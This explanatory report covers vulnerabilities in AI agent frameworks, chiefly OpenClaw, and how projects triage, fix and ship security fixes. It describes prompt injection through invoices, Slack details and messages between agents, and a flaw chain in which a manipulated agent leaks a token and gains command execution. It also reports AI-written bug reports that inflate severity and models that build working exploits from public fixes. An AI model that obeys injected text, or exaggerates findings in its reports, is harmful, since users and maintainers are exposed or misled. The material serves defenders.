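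A high advisory count shows that people have looked for flaws and found real ones, and that the project publishes them. It doesn't show how many flaws remain in the current version, because an advisory normally names a version that fixes the flaw. The count also depends on how the project groups flaws into advisories. Thirteen OpenClaw advisories describe a single mistake that developers repeated across messaging channels, and another project might have covered every instance in one advisory. In a young project, the count also follows the number of new flaws more closely than the quality of review, as the earlier calculation with *a* and *p* showed.

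A low count is even harder to interpret. When Lv and colleagues tried three tools on Langflow, the tools found 11, 3 and 0 vulnerabilities. A company that used only the third tool could have concluded that Langflow had no vulnerabilities.

### The mistakes that keep coming back

#### Judging a command by its text

OpenClaw checks the text of each command against a list of permitted commands before the command runs. The shell then parses the same text by its own rules. If the two interpretations differ, a forbidden command may pass the check.

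The maintainers fixed three such flaws between February 22 and 24. In one, the shell joined two lines of text that OpenClaw's parser had treated as separate, which revealed a hidden second command. Another involved BusyBox, a program that contains many smaller tools. When an owner approved one use of it, OpenClaw stored the approval for the whole program, so later commands could run through it without a prompt. In the third, OpenClaw blocked a dangerous option of the `sort` tool by its full name but missed the abbreviated form, which many command-line tools also accept.

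Each fix closed one gap but left the underlying approach in place. In June, GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, recorded a flaw that let combined shell options get past OpenClaw's recheck of a command. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend refusing any command that the parser can't fully interpret. A stronger option is to start permitted programs directly, without a shell that would interpret the command text a second time.

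#### Trusting a name that anyone can take

The adapters for Telegram, Google Chat, Discord, Matrix and other services had flaws similar to the one in Nextcloud Talk. On Telegram, each account has a permanent number and may also have a username, which someone else can claim if the user gives it up. An owner who had permitted "@alice" would have admitted the new holder of that name.

OpenClaw's automated tests didn't catch this because one of them was written to pass when a sender could get in by username. The maintainers removed the username match and reversed that test. They also wrote a repair tool that looks up the usernames in existing settings and replaces them with account numbers.

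Developers wrote each of the 15 adapters separately, and many made the same choice. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13 flaws. A reviewer who finds such a mistake in one adapter should check the others for it before writing the report.

#### Checking trust separately in each layer

OpenClaw's sandbox runs on Docker, a program for isolating software. Early versions passed the sandbox settings to Docker unchecked, on the assumption that the owner had written them. A malicious plugin or a manipulated agent that could edit the settings could have given the sandbox access to the host's files. The fix added 691 lines and removed 6, because OpenClaw had been relying on Docker's defaults and had no protection of its own to correct. The fixes for sender names, by contrast, mostly deleted code.

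GCVE (2026) also records a flaw from June that let a device regain access after the owner had revoked it, because another of the device's sessions was still active.

The Trail of Bits review found similar problems. Permissions got lost as a request passed through several steps, and the program sometimes used several internal names for the same thing. It also sometimes checked one resource and then acted on another. The lesson was that long-running agents should recheck permissions during a task, so that a withdrawn permission takes effect at once. The *OpenClaw Security Report* from the security company CertiK also lists weak links between senders and identities, and gaps between policy and execution. These reviewers could read earlier advisories, so their agreement is not fully independent, but they describe the same weaknesses in different parts of the program.

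Aider, an open-source coding assistant, shows the same pattern as OpenClaw. In Aider, one model can write a plan that a second model turns into edits. Lv and colleagues found that a setting in this handover switches off the check on the first model's output. They also confirmed a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker make a program contact an address of the attacker's choosing. Their tool found this flaw by connecting weaknesses that looked separate.

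#### How moderate flaws add up

Three OpenClaw flaws, each rated moderate or high, together let an attacker who could influence one tool call run any command on the owner's machine. The chain worked because each layer relied on the others for security.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| The program would connect to any address given for its Gateway | A way to set the address | A connection to the attacker's own server |
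| The agent could set that address in a tool call | Influence over the model | The Gateway's access token, which the program sends when it connects |
| A remote request could rewrite the list of approved commands | A valid access token | Permission to run any command |

A severity score rates one flaw at a time. The third flaw looks less serious on its own because an attacker needs a token to exploit it, but the first two flaws provide one. The maintainers limited the addresses an agent can choose and blocked remote changes to the approval list. Either change would have broken this chain, but only the second would also help if a token leaked some other way.

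Reviewers can look for such chains by listing what each flaw requires and what it provides, then checking whether one flaw provides what another requires. Flaws that look too minor to fix soon are worth including.

### Why no single fix ends prompt injection

The chain above starts with influence over the model, which an attacker can gain most directly through prompt injection. Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the text the model reads, but that count is a poor measure of the risk because OpenClaw doesn't treat an injection by itself as a vulnerability.

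In four of the advisories, outside text reached the model unnoticed through Slack channel details, log headers, the names of linked resources and folder paths. A maintainer can prevent this by filtering the text or leaving it out. But an assistant that files invoices has to read them, so the maintainer can't leave their text out, even though an invoice can also contain instructions to the model.

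Other software has a better defense against this kind of attack. A programmer can specify which part of a database query is a command and which is data, and the database won't execute the data. A language model receives both as text, with no equally firm separation between them. The rules for permitted commands don't solve the problem either. If an agent is allowed to send email, a manipulated model's request to send one looks the same as a genuine request.

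One OpenClaw fix shows the limits of a code change. OpenClaw lets one agent send messages to another, and it used to store these messages as if the user had typed them, so an attacker who controlled one agent could give orders to the next. The maintainers added a record of where each message came from and a short label that the receiving model can read. The label can prompt the model to be careful but doesn't force it to be.

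The outcome of an attack can also depend on which model the framework runs. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, built a set of 205 attack tests and ran OpenClaw with different models. Attempts to send data out never succeeded with GPT-5.4-Mini but succeeded 20% of the time with Kimi K2.5. The framework matters as well. With Kimi K2.5 in both, attempts to spread to other machines succeeded 8% of the time in OpenClaw and 67% in KimiClaw, a hosted service built on it. The tests cover 13 categories, so each rate is based on about 16 cases on average, and small differences mean little.

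A code reviewer can assume that the model already obeys the attacker, then check which files it can read, where it can send them, and which actions require a person's approval. The review can't make the model itself immune to attack. Suwansathit and colleagues propose labeling every piece of text the model receives with its origin, so that the framework can consider the origin when it authorizes a tool call. This would put the limit on the model's actions in the code, where a reviewer can test it.

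Agent frameworks still need to be checked for flaws when they use good models and careful prompts. Zhang and colleagues point to flaws in logging and error messages that an attacker could exploit even if the model refused every dangerous request.

### Scanners, AI reviewers, auditors and users

#### Code scanners

Static analysis searches source code for risky patterns without running it. To test it on an agent framework, Zhang and colleagues took 217 OpenClaw flaws published from April onward and ran two widely used scanners on the code as it was before each fix. Semgrep caught 47 (22%), CodeQL caught 30 (14%), and together they caught 68 (31%). These figures overstate how well the scanners did, because a flaw counted as caught if the scanner flagged anything in a file that the fix later changed.

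Most standard rules target ordinary web applications, which don't load skills or open a shell in response to a model's output. So Zhang and colleagues wrote 47 rules for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL, based on OpenClaw flaws published before April. With these rules added, Semgrep caught 67% of the later flaws and CodeQL caught 75%. A project's old advisories are therefore useful for finding new flaws of the same kinds.

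The two scanners with the added rules also produce many false alarms. On the whole OpenClaw codebase, they gave 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. One reviewer inspected 25 from each and judged three correct in each group. At that rate, a maintainer would have to read about eight warnings to find a correct one. The sample is small, but all six correct warnings came from narrow rules, even though broad rules produced the most warnings, so a maintainer could start with the narrow ones.

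Scanners do worst when the code looks normal but something is missing. A typical case is an incomplete list of forbidden items, such as OpenClaw's list of protected settings, which had become outdated. Scanners struggle with these flaws because nothing in the code shows which entries the list should contain. Even with the added rules, they caught only 38% and 50% of them.

#### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read a program's documentation along with its code and infer what the program should forbid. AISLE, a company that builds such a system, found 15 of the first 73 OpenClaw flaws, according to *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* by Fort, one of the company's founders. No other credited finder had more than nine. Of AISLE's 15 flaws, which included the Nextcloud Talk flaw, one was rated critical, nine high and five moderate.

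The critical flaw was in an extension for phone calls. The extension checked the caller's number against a list of permitted numbers, but it also let in callers with no number, who could then reach the agent and its tools. Most of AISLE's other findings also concerned who may reach the agent or approve its actions. The security company Praetorian reports that its own AI system found high-severity flaws in OpenClaw.

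Trail of Bits reviewed OpenClaw under Patch the Planet, a program it runs with OpenAI and describes in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). AI tools based on OpenAI's Codex helped with the search, and the company's engineers reviewed the results. The review found new vulnerabilities even though hundreds of advisories were already public.

#### Human auditors and users

People still have to decide what the program should allow. The Telegram test is a good example, because the code did exactly what its developers intended and someone had to question that intention. An auditor's time is expensive, so it makes sense to spend it on permissions, identity and the handovers between components, where scanners are weakest.

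Users notice other security problems. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, studied 358 issues with a security label in OpenClaw's public repository and judged that 180 described a concrete security problem. They also searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts and found 162 relevant ones, less than 1%. They did not test whether attackers could exploit the problems.

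The Reddit posts often describe how people run the program. One describes an installation with a Gateway open to the network, a disabled sandbox, unencrypted passwords and poor logs. A scanner that reads only the source code would miss these problems because they are in the owner's settings. If many users make the same risky choice, the maintainers can change the default even when there is no bug to fix.

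A maintainer with limited time can reasonably run a few narrow scanner rules on every change and use an AI reviewer for each larger release, asking it to demonstrate each flaw on a test copy. Human auditors can then concentrate on the permission rules.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Even after a thorough review, another may find new vulnerabilities. A maintainer told Trail of Bits that its review had found nine in four days, in code that had been audited the year before and reviewed by AI many times since.

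The overlap between two reviews gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 flaws and another finds 30 in the same version, with 10 in common. The second reviewer has found 10 of the first one's 40, or a quarter. If that reviewer finds about a quarter of all flaws, then 30 is a quarter of the total, and the total is about 120. In general, if the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ flaws and share m of them, the estimate is

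N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

Together the two have found 40 + 30 − 10 = 60 different flaws out of an estimated 120, so about 60 remain undiscovered. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With 7 shared flaws the estimated total would be 171, and with 13 it would be 92.

The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all flaws are about equally easy to find. Two AI reviewers built on the same model, or on models with similar training, are likely to find and miss the same flaws. Their findings then overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low.

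Suppose the code has 120 flaws, but reviewers of this type can recognize only 60 of them. One finds 40 and the other 30, and by chance they share about 20. The formula gives a total of 40 × 30 / 20 = 60 flaws. The reviewers have found 50 different ones, so it looks as if 10 are left, when the true number is 70. Adding a third reviewer of the same type would probably give much the same estimate.

Zhang and colleagues' scanner results can be used to check the formula, because their test contained 217 known flaws. Semgrep caught 47, CodeQL caught 30, and together they caught 68, so both tools caught 9 of the same flaws. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of about 157, which is too low. With an overlap of only nine, chance could explain much of the gap, but an underestimate is also what one would expect if the two tools find the same easy cases.

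Reviewers can also overlap too little. If one examines the Gateway and the other the messaging channels, they will find few of the same flaws even if together they have found nearly everything, and the estimate will be far too high. In a separate comment to Trail of Bits, a maintainer liked that the review began by discussing which parts of the code had received less attention. That is a good way to find new flaws, but it makes the overlap with earlier reviews useless for the estimate.

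Published advisories can't replace a direct comparison of reviewers' findings, because they can miss overlap. Once a flaw is public, other people have little reason to report it again, and a project may close a second report without adding a credit. Fort counted 75 credits on OpenClaw's first 73 advisories, which, taken at face value, would imply almost no overlap and a huge number of hidden flaws. A maintainer who wants a usable estimate of hidden flaws should give the same version to two reviewers of different kinds, such as an AI system and a human auditor, keep their results separate until both have finished, and record every duplicate. If the reviewers have to be similar, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

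## Sorting reports and writing fixes

Between January 10 and April 30, 2026, people filed 1,309 private security reports with OpenClaw, almost 12 a day. The maintainers published 535 of them as advisories and closed 746 as invalid, according to a post by Steinberger on the OpenClaw blog. He writes that everything used to stop for a security report, which was annoying when it happened five times a year but became unworkable at fifteen times a day.

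Triage means deciding which reports are real, new and serious, and in what order to act on them. Severity labels were little help with this at OpenClaw. Of the 109 reports marked critical, the maintainers closed 95 (87%) as invalid, compared with 54% of the rest. Part of that gap may exist because the maintainers lower the rating of real but exaggerated reports, which removes them from the critical group. The other 14 critical reports were real, so someone still has to look at every report marked critical soon after it arrives.

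### From report to release

Most projects take a report through roughly these steps, though small ones may combine a few.

| Step | What the maintainer does | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | Takes the report through a private channel | Finders post flaws publicly because they can't find the address |
| Check the scope | Compares the claim with a written list of what the software should prevent | Maintainers argue about the same kind of report again and again |
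| Reproduce | Runs the finder's steps on the current release | Reports stay open because they sound plausible |
| Look for duplicates | Searches open reports, advisories and earlier fixes | Two people fix the same flaw separately |
| Rate the severity | Works out who can reach the flaw and what they gain | Nearly everything is critical |
| Fix | Changes the code that causes the flaw | A similar report arrives weeks later |
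| Add a regression test | Writes a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new | The flaw comes back in a later version |
| Draft the advisory | Lists the affected versions and the fixed one, and credits the finder | Users can't tell whether they need to update |
| Release | Publishes the fixed version together with the advisory | The fix sits in the public code for weeks without a release |

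Under OpenClaw's *Security Policy*, as of June 2026, finders should report a flaw privately to the repository that contains it, or by email if they don't know which repository that is. They must include steps to reproduce the problem, the harm they demonstrated and a suggested fix. Reports are handled fastest if they also name the exact file, function and lines, and include a working proof of concept against the latest code or release. A claim about a released version needs evidence from the package that users install, because the code on GitHub may differ from it.

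ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for skills and plugins, has its own channel for security reports. OpenClaw uses it only for flaws in the marketplace itself and sends reports about someone else's skill to that skill's publisher. Because ClawHub runs on the project's own servers, users don't have to install anything when it changes, and the project doesn't publish ClawHub's flaws by default. Outsiders therefore can't judge ClawHub's security record by counting advisories.

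The skill directory SkillsMP keeps a copy of OpenClaw's triage checklist. The reviewer first asks whether the attacker in the report already holds a position that OpenClaw trusts, then whether the bug exists in the latest release, and finally whether the attack actually crosses a boundary. This order is sensible because the early questions take minutes, while reproducing an attack can take hours. The reviewer can close the report, keep it open, or keep it open with a narrower claim.

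GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), a copy of a July OpenClaw advisory, makes a narrow claim. A model could supply an address on the local machine, and OpenClaw would send the Gateway's credentials there. The advisory covers only that feature and states that logged-in owners and installed plugins remain trusted.

Severity scores are approximate. Two OpenClaw flaws from March have scores under two versions of CVSS. OSV's *GHSA-3x3x-h76w-hp98* (2026) lists 7.1 under version 3 and 6.0 under version 4, while OSV's *GHSA-7f4q-9rqh-x36p* (2026) lists 7.8 and 5.1. Moving from version 3 to version 4 lowers both flaws from high to medium and reverses which one is rated worse. It makes more sense to use scores to sort flaws into rough bands, then order the fixes within each band by who can reach the flaw in a default installation.

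Duplicate reports can even reach publication. OSV's *GHSA-w7m7-3xcf-mp48* (2026) records an OpenClaw advisory that was published on June 16 and withdrawn two days later because another advisory already covered the flaw.

OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* (2026) is a reasonable model for a finished advisory. It links to the change that fixed the flaw, mentions the new regression tests, names the fixed version and credits the finder.

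### What OpenClaw declines to treat as a vulnerability

Much of OpenClaw's policy lists the kinds of reports that the maintainers will normally close. Steinberger says they needed a way to tell real violations from intended behavior, and something to point to when closing bad reports. He mocks one type of report in which the reporter argues that the agent lets attackers run commands because it runs commands itself.

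| Report | Why OpenClaw closes it | What would make it a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text made the model misbehave | The project assumes that models can be manipulated | The attack also gets past a login, policy, approval or sandbox |
| An installed plugin read files or ran commands | Plugins have the same trust as the program | The plugin loaded without permission |
| One user of a shared Gateway read another's chats | A Gateway is for one owner or people who trust each other | The reader got in without a valid login |
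| Someone edited the agent's memory files | Anyone who can edit them counts as the owner | An outsider found a way to write to them |
| A command check warns about a trick in one place but misses it in another | The warnings are an extra precaution | The trick gets a forbidden command to run |

These rules follow from OpenClaw's design for one trusted owner, and without them the maintainers would have to keep debating the same design decisions. But a closed report may still describe a danger. By default, any agent that has tools and runs outside the sandbox can read the conversations of every other agent on the same Gateway. OpenClaw doesn't consider this a vulnerability. If an owner has one agent that reads email from strangers and another that handles taxes, someone could manipulate the first through an email and read the second one's conversations. OpenClaw documents the settings that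 prevent this, but the owner has to know about them.

Maintainers should therefore keep count of the reports they decline, because repeated reports of the same problem may point to a default worth changing. The policy still allows the project to fix some out-of-scope problems as extra protection.

A written scope can also stop bad reports before anyone sends them. *not a security issue* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that had read curl's policy. The reviewer found a bug that an attacker could trigger only by controlling the options a user gives to curl. Because the policy excluded such cases, it filed the bug as a quality problem. The run produced fewer false reports than comparable runs on projects without a written policy. Trail of Bits got far fewer false positives when its AI tools used the security documentation of PyCA, a group of Python cryptography projects. The company recommends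 a file listing the documents AI tools should read, because models without such guidance rate everything as critical.

A written scope can save maintainers a lot of time. Suppose a project gets 15 reports a day and each takes an hour to reproduce. That is 15 hours of work a day, nearly enough for two full-time people. If 57% of the reports are invalid, as at OpenClaw, and the scope lets a maintainer close each of those in ten minutes, the total falls to about eight hours. The real saving would be smaller, because some invalid reports look valid until someone tries to reproduce them.

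### More reports everywhere

OpenClaw is an extreme case of a general increase in reported vulnerabilities. In their November 2026 study, Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 new CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% from July to October 2026, and it still rose when they compared only the same issuers and types of flaw.

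CVE records also leave out invalid reports, which take up maintainers' time. The share of reports that turn out to be real ranges from about 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library. If each report took an hour to check, curl's maintainers would spend about 20 hours for each real vulnerability.

### What happened at curl

curl is a widely used open-source tool for transferring data over the internet. It isn't an agent framework, but Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, has documented the flood of AI-written reports in unusual detail.

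The curl project began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019 through HackerOne, a platform that connects people who find vulnerabilities with software makers. By January 2026, the program had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026). That is a little over $1,100 per vulnerability, and Stenberg was happy with the result.

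By then, however, most reports were worthless. In his weekly email of September 19, 2025, Stenberg described two AI-written reports whose proof-of-concept code didn't use curl. That week he also received several accurate, detailed reports, most of them from one researcher, Joshua Rogers. Stenberg banned some of the worst reporters and added their work to a public list of AI slop.

The bounty ended on January 31, 2026. Stenberg wrote that the invalid reports took a serious mental toll and were sometimes slow to disprove. He also felt that many reporters acted in bad faith, twisting whatever they found into a critical vulnerability and rarely helping to improve curl. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the bounty gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems.

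At the same time, curl moved its reporting channel from HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026) that this was a mistake, and reports went back to HackerOne on March 1, still without a reward. Two weeks later, he noted in his weekly email that no reporter had questioned the lack of payment.

The reports kept coming, and their quality improved. In April, Stenberg described an avalanche of reports followed by several days without any, and joked that higher prices for using AI might explain the lull. By October he was describing a high volume of high-quality reports, mostly about flaws of low or medium severity. At least one flaw was more serious, and the project moved its October 14 release forward by a few weeks to fix it along with 21 others, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

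Valid reports also take work, since each needs a fix, a test, an advisory and a release, none of which is needed once a report is disproved. At curl, six people assess the reports, all without pay, as Stenberg writes in *The 2026 curl team*.

### Four ways to reduce the load

#### Requiring proof

Requiring a working proof shifts effort from the maintainer to the finder, who has to run the attack before claiming it works. But maintainers still have to test the proof against the real program, as the proof code that didn't use curl shows. A strict requirement may also put off users who notice something wrong but can't build an attack. Steinberger would rather read a slightly broken report with a real reproduction than a perfectly formatted one without, and that preference seems right.

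Lbath and colleagues found two bounty programs that now require proof. They rate the evidence for this rule as weak because they found no measurement of its effect. Requiring proof is easy to try, and a project that does so should compare the share of valid reports before and after.

#### Dropping the bounty

curl's reports improved after the money ended, but AI models also improved during those months, so it is hard to say how much the bounty mattered. OpenClaw's record suggests that ending a bounty is not enough, because the project pays nothing for reports and still closed 57% of them as invalid. Steinberger's explanation is that every CVE against such a famous project is a career trophy. He would like to see more credit for people who fix a flaw than for those who file the scariest title.

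Ending a bounty also has a drawback, since curl's had attracted skilled researchers. A project with money could instead pay for accepted fixes, which would reward the work it lacks people to do. Lbath and colleagues similarly advise funders to pay for review and patches before paying for further findings.

#### Opting in to machine reports

According to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic started OSS Scanner in October 2026. It sends AI-written vulnerability reports without human review, but only to open-source projects that sign up, so projects can decide whether they have time for them. The idea comes from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them many unusual inputs.

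curl joined at the end of October and got its first automated email on November 5, as Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. It is too early to tell how useful the service is. One clear difference from OSS-Fuzz is that a crash found by feeding in inputs comes with the input that caused it, so the maintainer can simply run it again. An AI report is only as easy to check as the proof it includes.

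#### Letting outsiders check first

Under Patch the Planet, the program that reviewed OpenClaw, Trail of Bits engineers check every finding before a maintainer sees it. They reproduce it, compare it with the project's documentation, remove duplicates, correct the severity rating and often write a patch. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says these checks are necessary because even the company's strongest models produce many false positives.

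Maintainers quoted by Trail of Bits liked the results. One said all the findings were correct and came with patches that needed only minor changes. The same maintainer said other AI-written reports are usually right that a bug exists but almost always wrong about the project's security model. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so the comments can't show how often maintainers were dissatisfied.

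Giving each project an engineer for a full week is the most helpful of the four remedies for an overloaded project, but it is also the most expensive, and there is a waiting list. Maintainers without this help can still write down their framework's scope and require proof today. Signing up for unreviewed machine reports makes sense once they have dealt with the reports they already have.

### How many reports lead to a fix

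Lbath and colleagues compared programs that reach maintainers by different routes. The table contains most of their figures.

| Route | Program | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the project's own work | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Selected reports | Google's Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Selected reports | Google's Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% |
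| Bulk reports | syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Bulk reports | Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Bulk reports | Anthropic, reviewed by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Bulk reports | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Project Zero is a team of human researchers, Big Sleep is an AI agent, and syzbot is an automated tester for the Linux kernel. The shares of their reports that get fixed may differ partly because maintainers fix a few carefully chosen reports and ignore large batches, but other differences between the programs also affect the shares.

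The age of the reports is one of them. OpenAI announced Patch the Planet on June 22, about 136 days before the count in early November. If it had sent reports at a steady rate and maintainers had fixed every one after exactly 100 days, only reports from the first 36 days would have been fixed by November. The share would have been 36/136, or about 26%, so the actual 24% is consistent with maintainers working at a normal speed. Big Sleep has been reporting flaws since 2024, so maintainers have had much longer to fix its early reports.

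Invalid reports also lower the share fixed, because there is nothing to fix. They probably have little effect on the share for Anthropic's reviewed reports, since outside firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they had assessed by May. Reports that Anthropic sent directly may include more invalid ones, but they may also be newer or less serious, so the gap between 25% and 5% doesn't measure the value of a human check.

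Severity matters because a maintainer with ten reports will sensibly fix the dangerous ones first and let a harmless memory leak wait. Findings are likely to deserve attention if a program selects 87 of them to report, but many won't if it sends thousands.

Comparing OSS-Fuzz with syzbot avoids the age problem, because both figures count fixes within 90 days of the report. The gap is still large, at 71% for OSS-Fuzz and 26% for syzbot. The two test different software, so the reporting route may not explain the whole gap, but syzbot's figure shows that well before AI started writing bulk reports, maintainers left most of them unfixed after 90 days.

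Judging by Patch the Planet's own dashboard, writing patches seems to have held up more reports so far than getting maintainers to accept them. On November 5, the dashboard showed 2,055 reported issues, of which 1,376 were still waiting for a patch. Maintainers had merged 472 of the 679 patches written, or about 70%, and the other 207 were open. The final acceptance rate may differ, since maintainers could still merge or reject the open patches.

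### How long a fix takes

The best long record of response times comes from the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure program that gives software makers 120 days to fix a flaw. Lbath and colleagues measured the time from report to release for a sample of 1,417 of its advisories. The median was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, even though the number of CVE records more than doubled in the last of those years.

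The median includes only fixed cases, so it doesn't show that maintainers are coping. A report left untouched for three years has no effect on it. The deadline probably also affects the median, since half the fixes arrive shortly before the deadline or after it. The median jumped to 148 days in the most recent quarter, but the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 cases.

The figure also comes from a single program and doesn't measure agent frameworks. Other projects are much faster. Chrome fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, fixed eight flaws reported through Patch the Planet within hours. Framework maintainers who publish a release every few days have little excuse for taking 100 days to fix a serious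 flaw, unless the fix requires a redesign.

### How fixes fail

In a 2017 study cited by Lbath and colleagues, Frank Li and Vern Paxson found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes had not fully removed the vulnerability. At that time, people wrote the fixes and had far fewer reports to handle. Published fixes can still be incomplete, but the 7% rate may not hold in 2026.

#### The cause remains

The fixes made in late February to OpenClaw's check on permitted commands left its underlying weakness in place. In March, OSV published advisories for more ways around the check, including attaching a value directly to a short option and running a program that matched only by file name when the policy specified a full path. Another bypass followed in June.

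The duplicate June advisory also concerned a familiar mistake, trust in changeable display names, this time in OpenClaw's adapter for the messaging service Zalo.

A second report about the same check is a sign that the maintainers should look for the cause before fixing another symptom. Trail of Bits has built an AI pipeline that searches a project's code for vulnerabilities similar to its past ones. Regression tests should cover the general rule as well as the reported case, because a test for one forbidden spelling of an option would pass even if other spellings still worked.

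#### The fix adds a flaw

Every fix is new code, and AI now writes more of it. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) compared AI-written patches with developers' own patches for more than 20,000 issues in popular Python projects. They counted a new vulnerability only if at least two of three scanners flagged the changed file and a person then confirmed the finding.

Llama 3.3, an older model with downloadable weights, introduced 135 vulnerabilities, while the developers introduced 12 on the same issues. On a smaller set of 2,294 issues, the newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced 3 and the developers introduced 2. That difference is too small to mean much. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, introduced 44 on the same smaller set, but 35 of them came from three issues.

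These were mostly ordinary bug fixes, and the researchers judged them before any human review. The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The more durable finding may be that vulnerabilities were more common in patches that changed many files, and that most of Llama's came from bug reports without code examples, expected behavior or steps to reproduce the problem. Maintainers who require a proper reproduction of the bug may therefore get safer patches as well as fewer false reports.

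Stronger systems do better. OpenAI says it had to undo only 0.53% of the fixes from its Defense Factory, a repair service for selected partners. But a fix that leaves a hole open can go unnoticed, because people undo fixes when something visibly breaks. Lbath and colleagues conclude that most patches from publicly available AI systems are sound, but that each is still worth checking. AI can help with the checking, though not reliably enough to do it alone. In one test, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reading of a fix 85% of the time.

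For a security fix, the reviewer should run the original attack, then a few variations, and then test the normal uses that the change might break. Steinberger admits that OpenClaw gave up some features to ship security fixes quickly. That can be a fair trade when the flaw is serious, but users who would lose a feature may stay on the old version.

#### Older versions are left out

A fix in the newest version doesn't help people who stay on an older one. If the project still supports that version, someone has to backport the fix, which means adapting it to the older code. This can be hard when the code around the flaw has changed, and a patch that applies without errors may still miss a path to the flaw in the older code.

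The maintainer can check a fix by running the finder's attack on every supported version, before and after applying it. The results also show which versions belong in the advisory. AI appears well suited to backporting because it can work from a correct fix. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux kernel maintainers accepted all the backports that the makers of one agent submitted. A project that doesn't want to backport fixes should say clearly which versions it no longer fixes.

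### When two people find the same flaw

An embargo is the period in coordinated disclosure when the finder and the maintainers keep a flaw secret. It works best if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. At the older estimate of 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else finds it during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4%. If AI tools raise the rate to, say, 20% a month, the chance over the same period would be about 49%.

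Three parties reported the PHP flaw in October 2026, and attackers were trying to exploit it before the embargo ended. Secrecy was therefore keeping information from users that some attackers already had. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as public, on the reasonable assumption that others can find it the same way. However, this can alert more attackers to the bug before users have a fix.

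OpenClaw asks finders to search its published advisories for duplicates, and it may close a later report in favor of the earliest good one. But finders can't see each other's private reports, so only the maintainers can notice a duplicate during an embargo. If they close the second report without explanation, its author may assume that nobody is working on the flaw and publish the details. Maintainers can reduce this risk by telling both finders that another report exists, agreeing with them on one publication date and crediting both.

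The second report should also shorten the embargo. Two independent discoveries within a few weeks suggest that someone else is likely to find the flaw, and that person may not report it. For a serious flaw, that is a good reason to release the fix as soon as it passes its tests, even if most of the 90 days remain.

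## Installing fixes before attackers use the flaw

Publishing a fix gives users and attackers the same information at the same time. Users have to install the fix before attackers work out what it repairs and build an attack on the old version. Security researchers call such a flaw an N-day because it has been public for some number of days. The patch gap is the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches a user's machine.

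### What a fix gives away

An attacker can compare the code from before and after a fix (patch diffing). A release may contain hundreds of changes, but the ones that add a permission check or reject some input stand out. For instance, OpenClaw's fix for Nextcloud Talk removed a check that relied on the sender's display name, so anyone who read the change could see that a copied name would pass that check in older versions.

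Other parts of a fix can reveal even more. A regression test often contains the exact input that triggers the flaw, and an advisory may name the affected feature and explain what goes wrong. Users need some of these details to judge how urgent an update is, and outsiders need them to check the fix, so a project can't leave them out.

In an open project, the patch gap often begins before the release, when the corrected code becomes public. A company with closed code can avoid this early part of the gap. Once the update is released, however, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new compiled versions of the program, which is harder than comparing source code.

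OpenClaw's frequent releases should keep the first part of the gap short. A maintainer can shorten it further by preparing the fix in a private copy of the code, then publishing the change, the new version and the advisory together. The maintainer can keep the regression test private for a few more weeks.

### Attacks built from fixes in hours

Patch diffing used to take scarce experts days or weeks. The WannaCry worm of 2017 appeared 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much Anthropic's models speed this up. They chose 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. The models received the changed code and working copies of the engine from before and after each fix, but not the regression test or the advisory. An attack counted only if it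 read a secret file on the unpatched copy and failed on the patched one.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners, crashed the old engine through 14 of the 18 flaws and built working attacks from 8. The first attack took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.8, built two attacks. Fixes appeared in Firefox's public code a median of 19 days before the release that contained them, so an attacker with a model like Mythos Preview could have had weeks before any user could install the fix.

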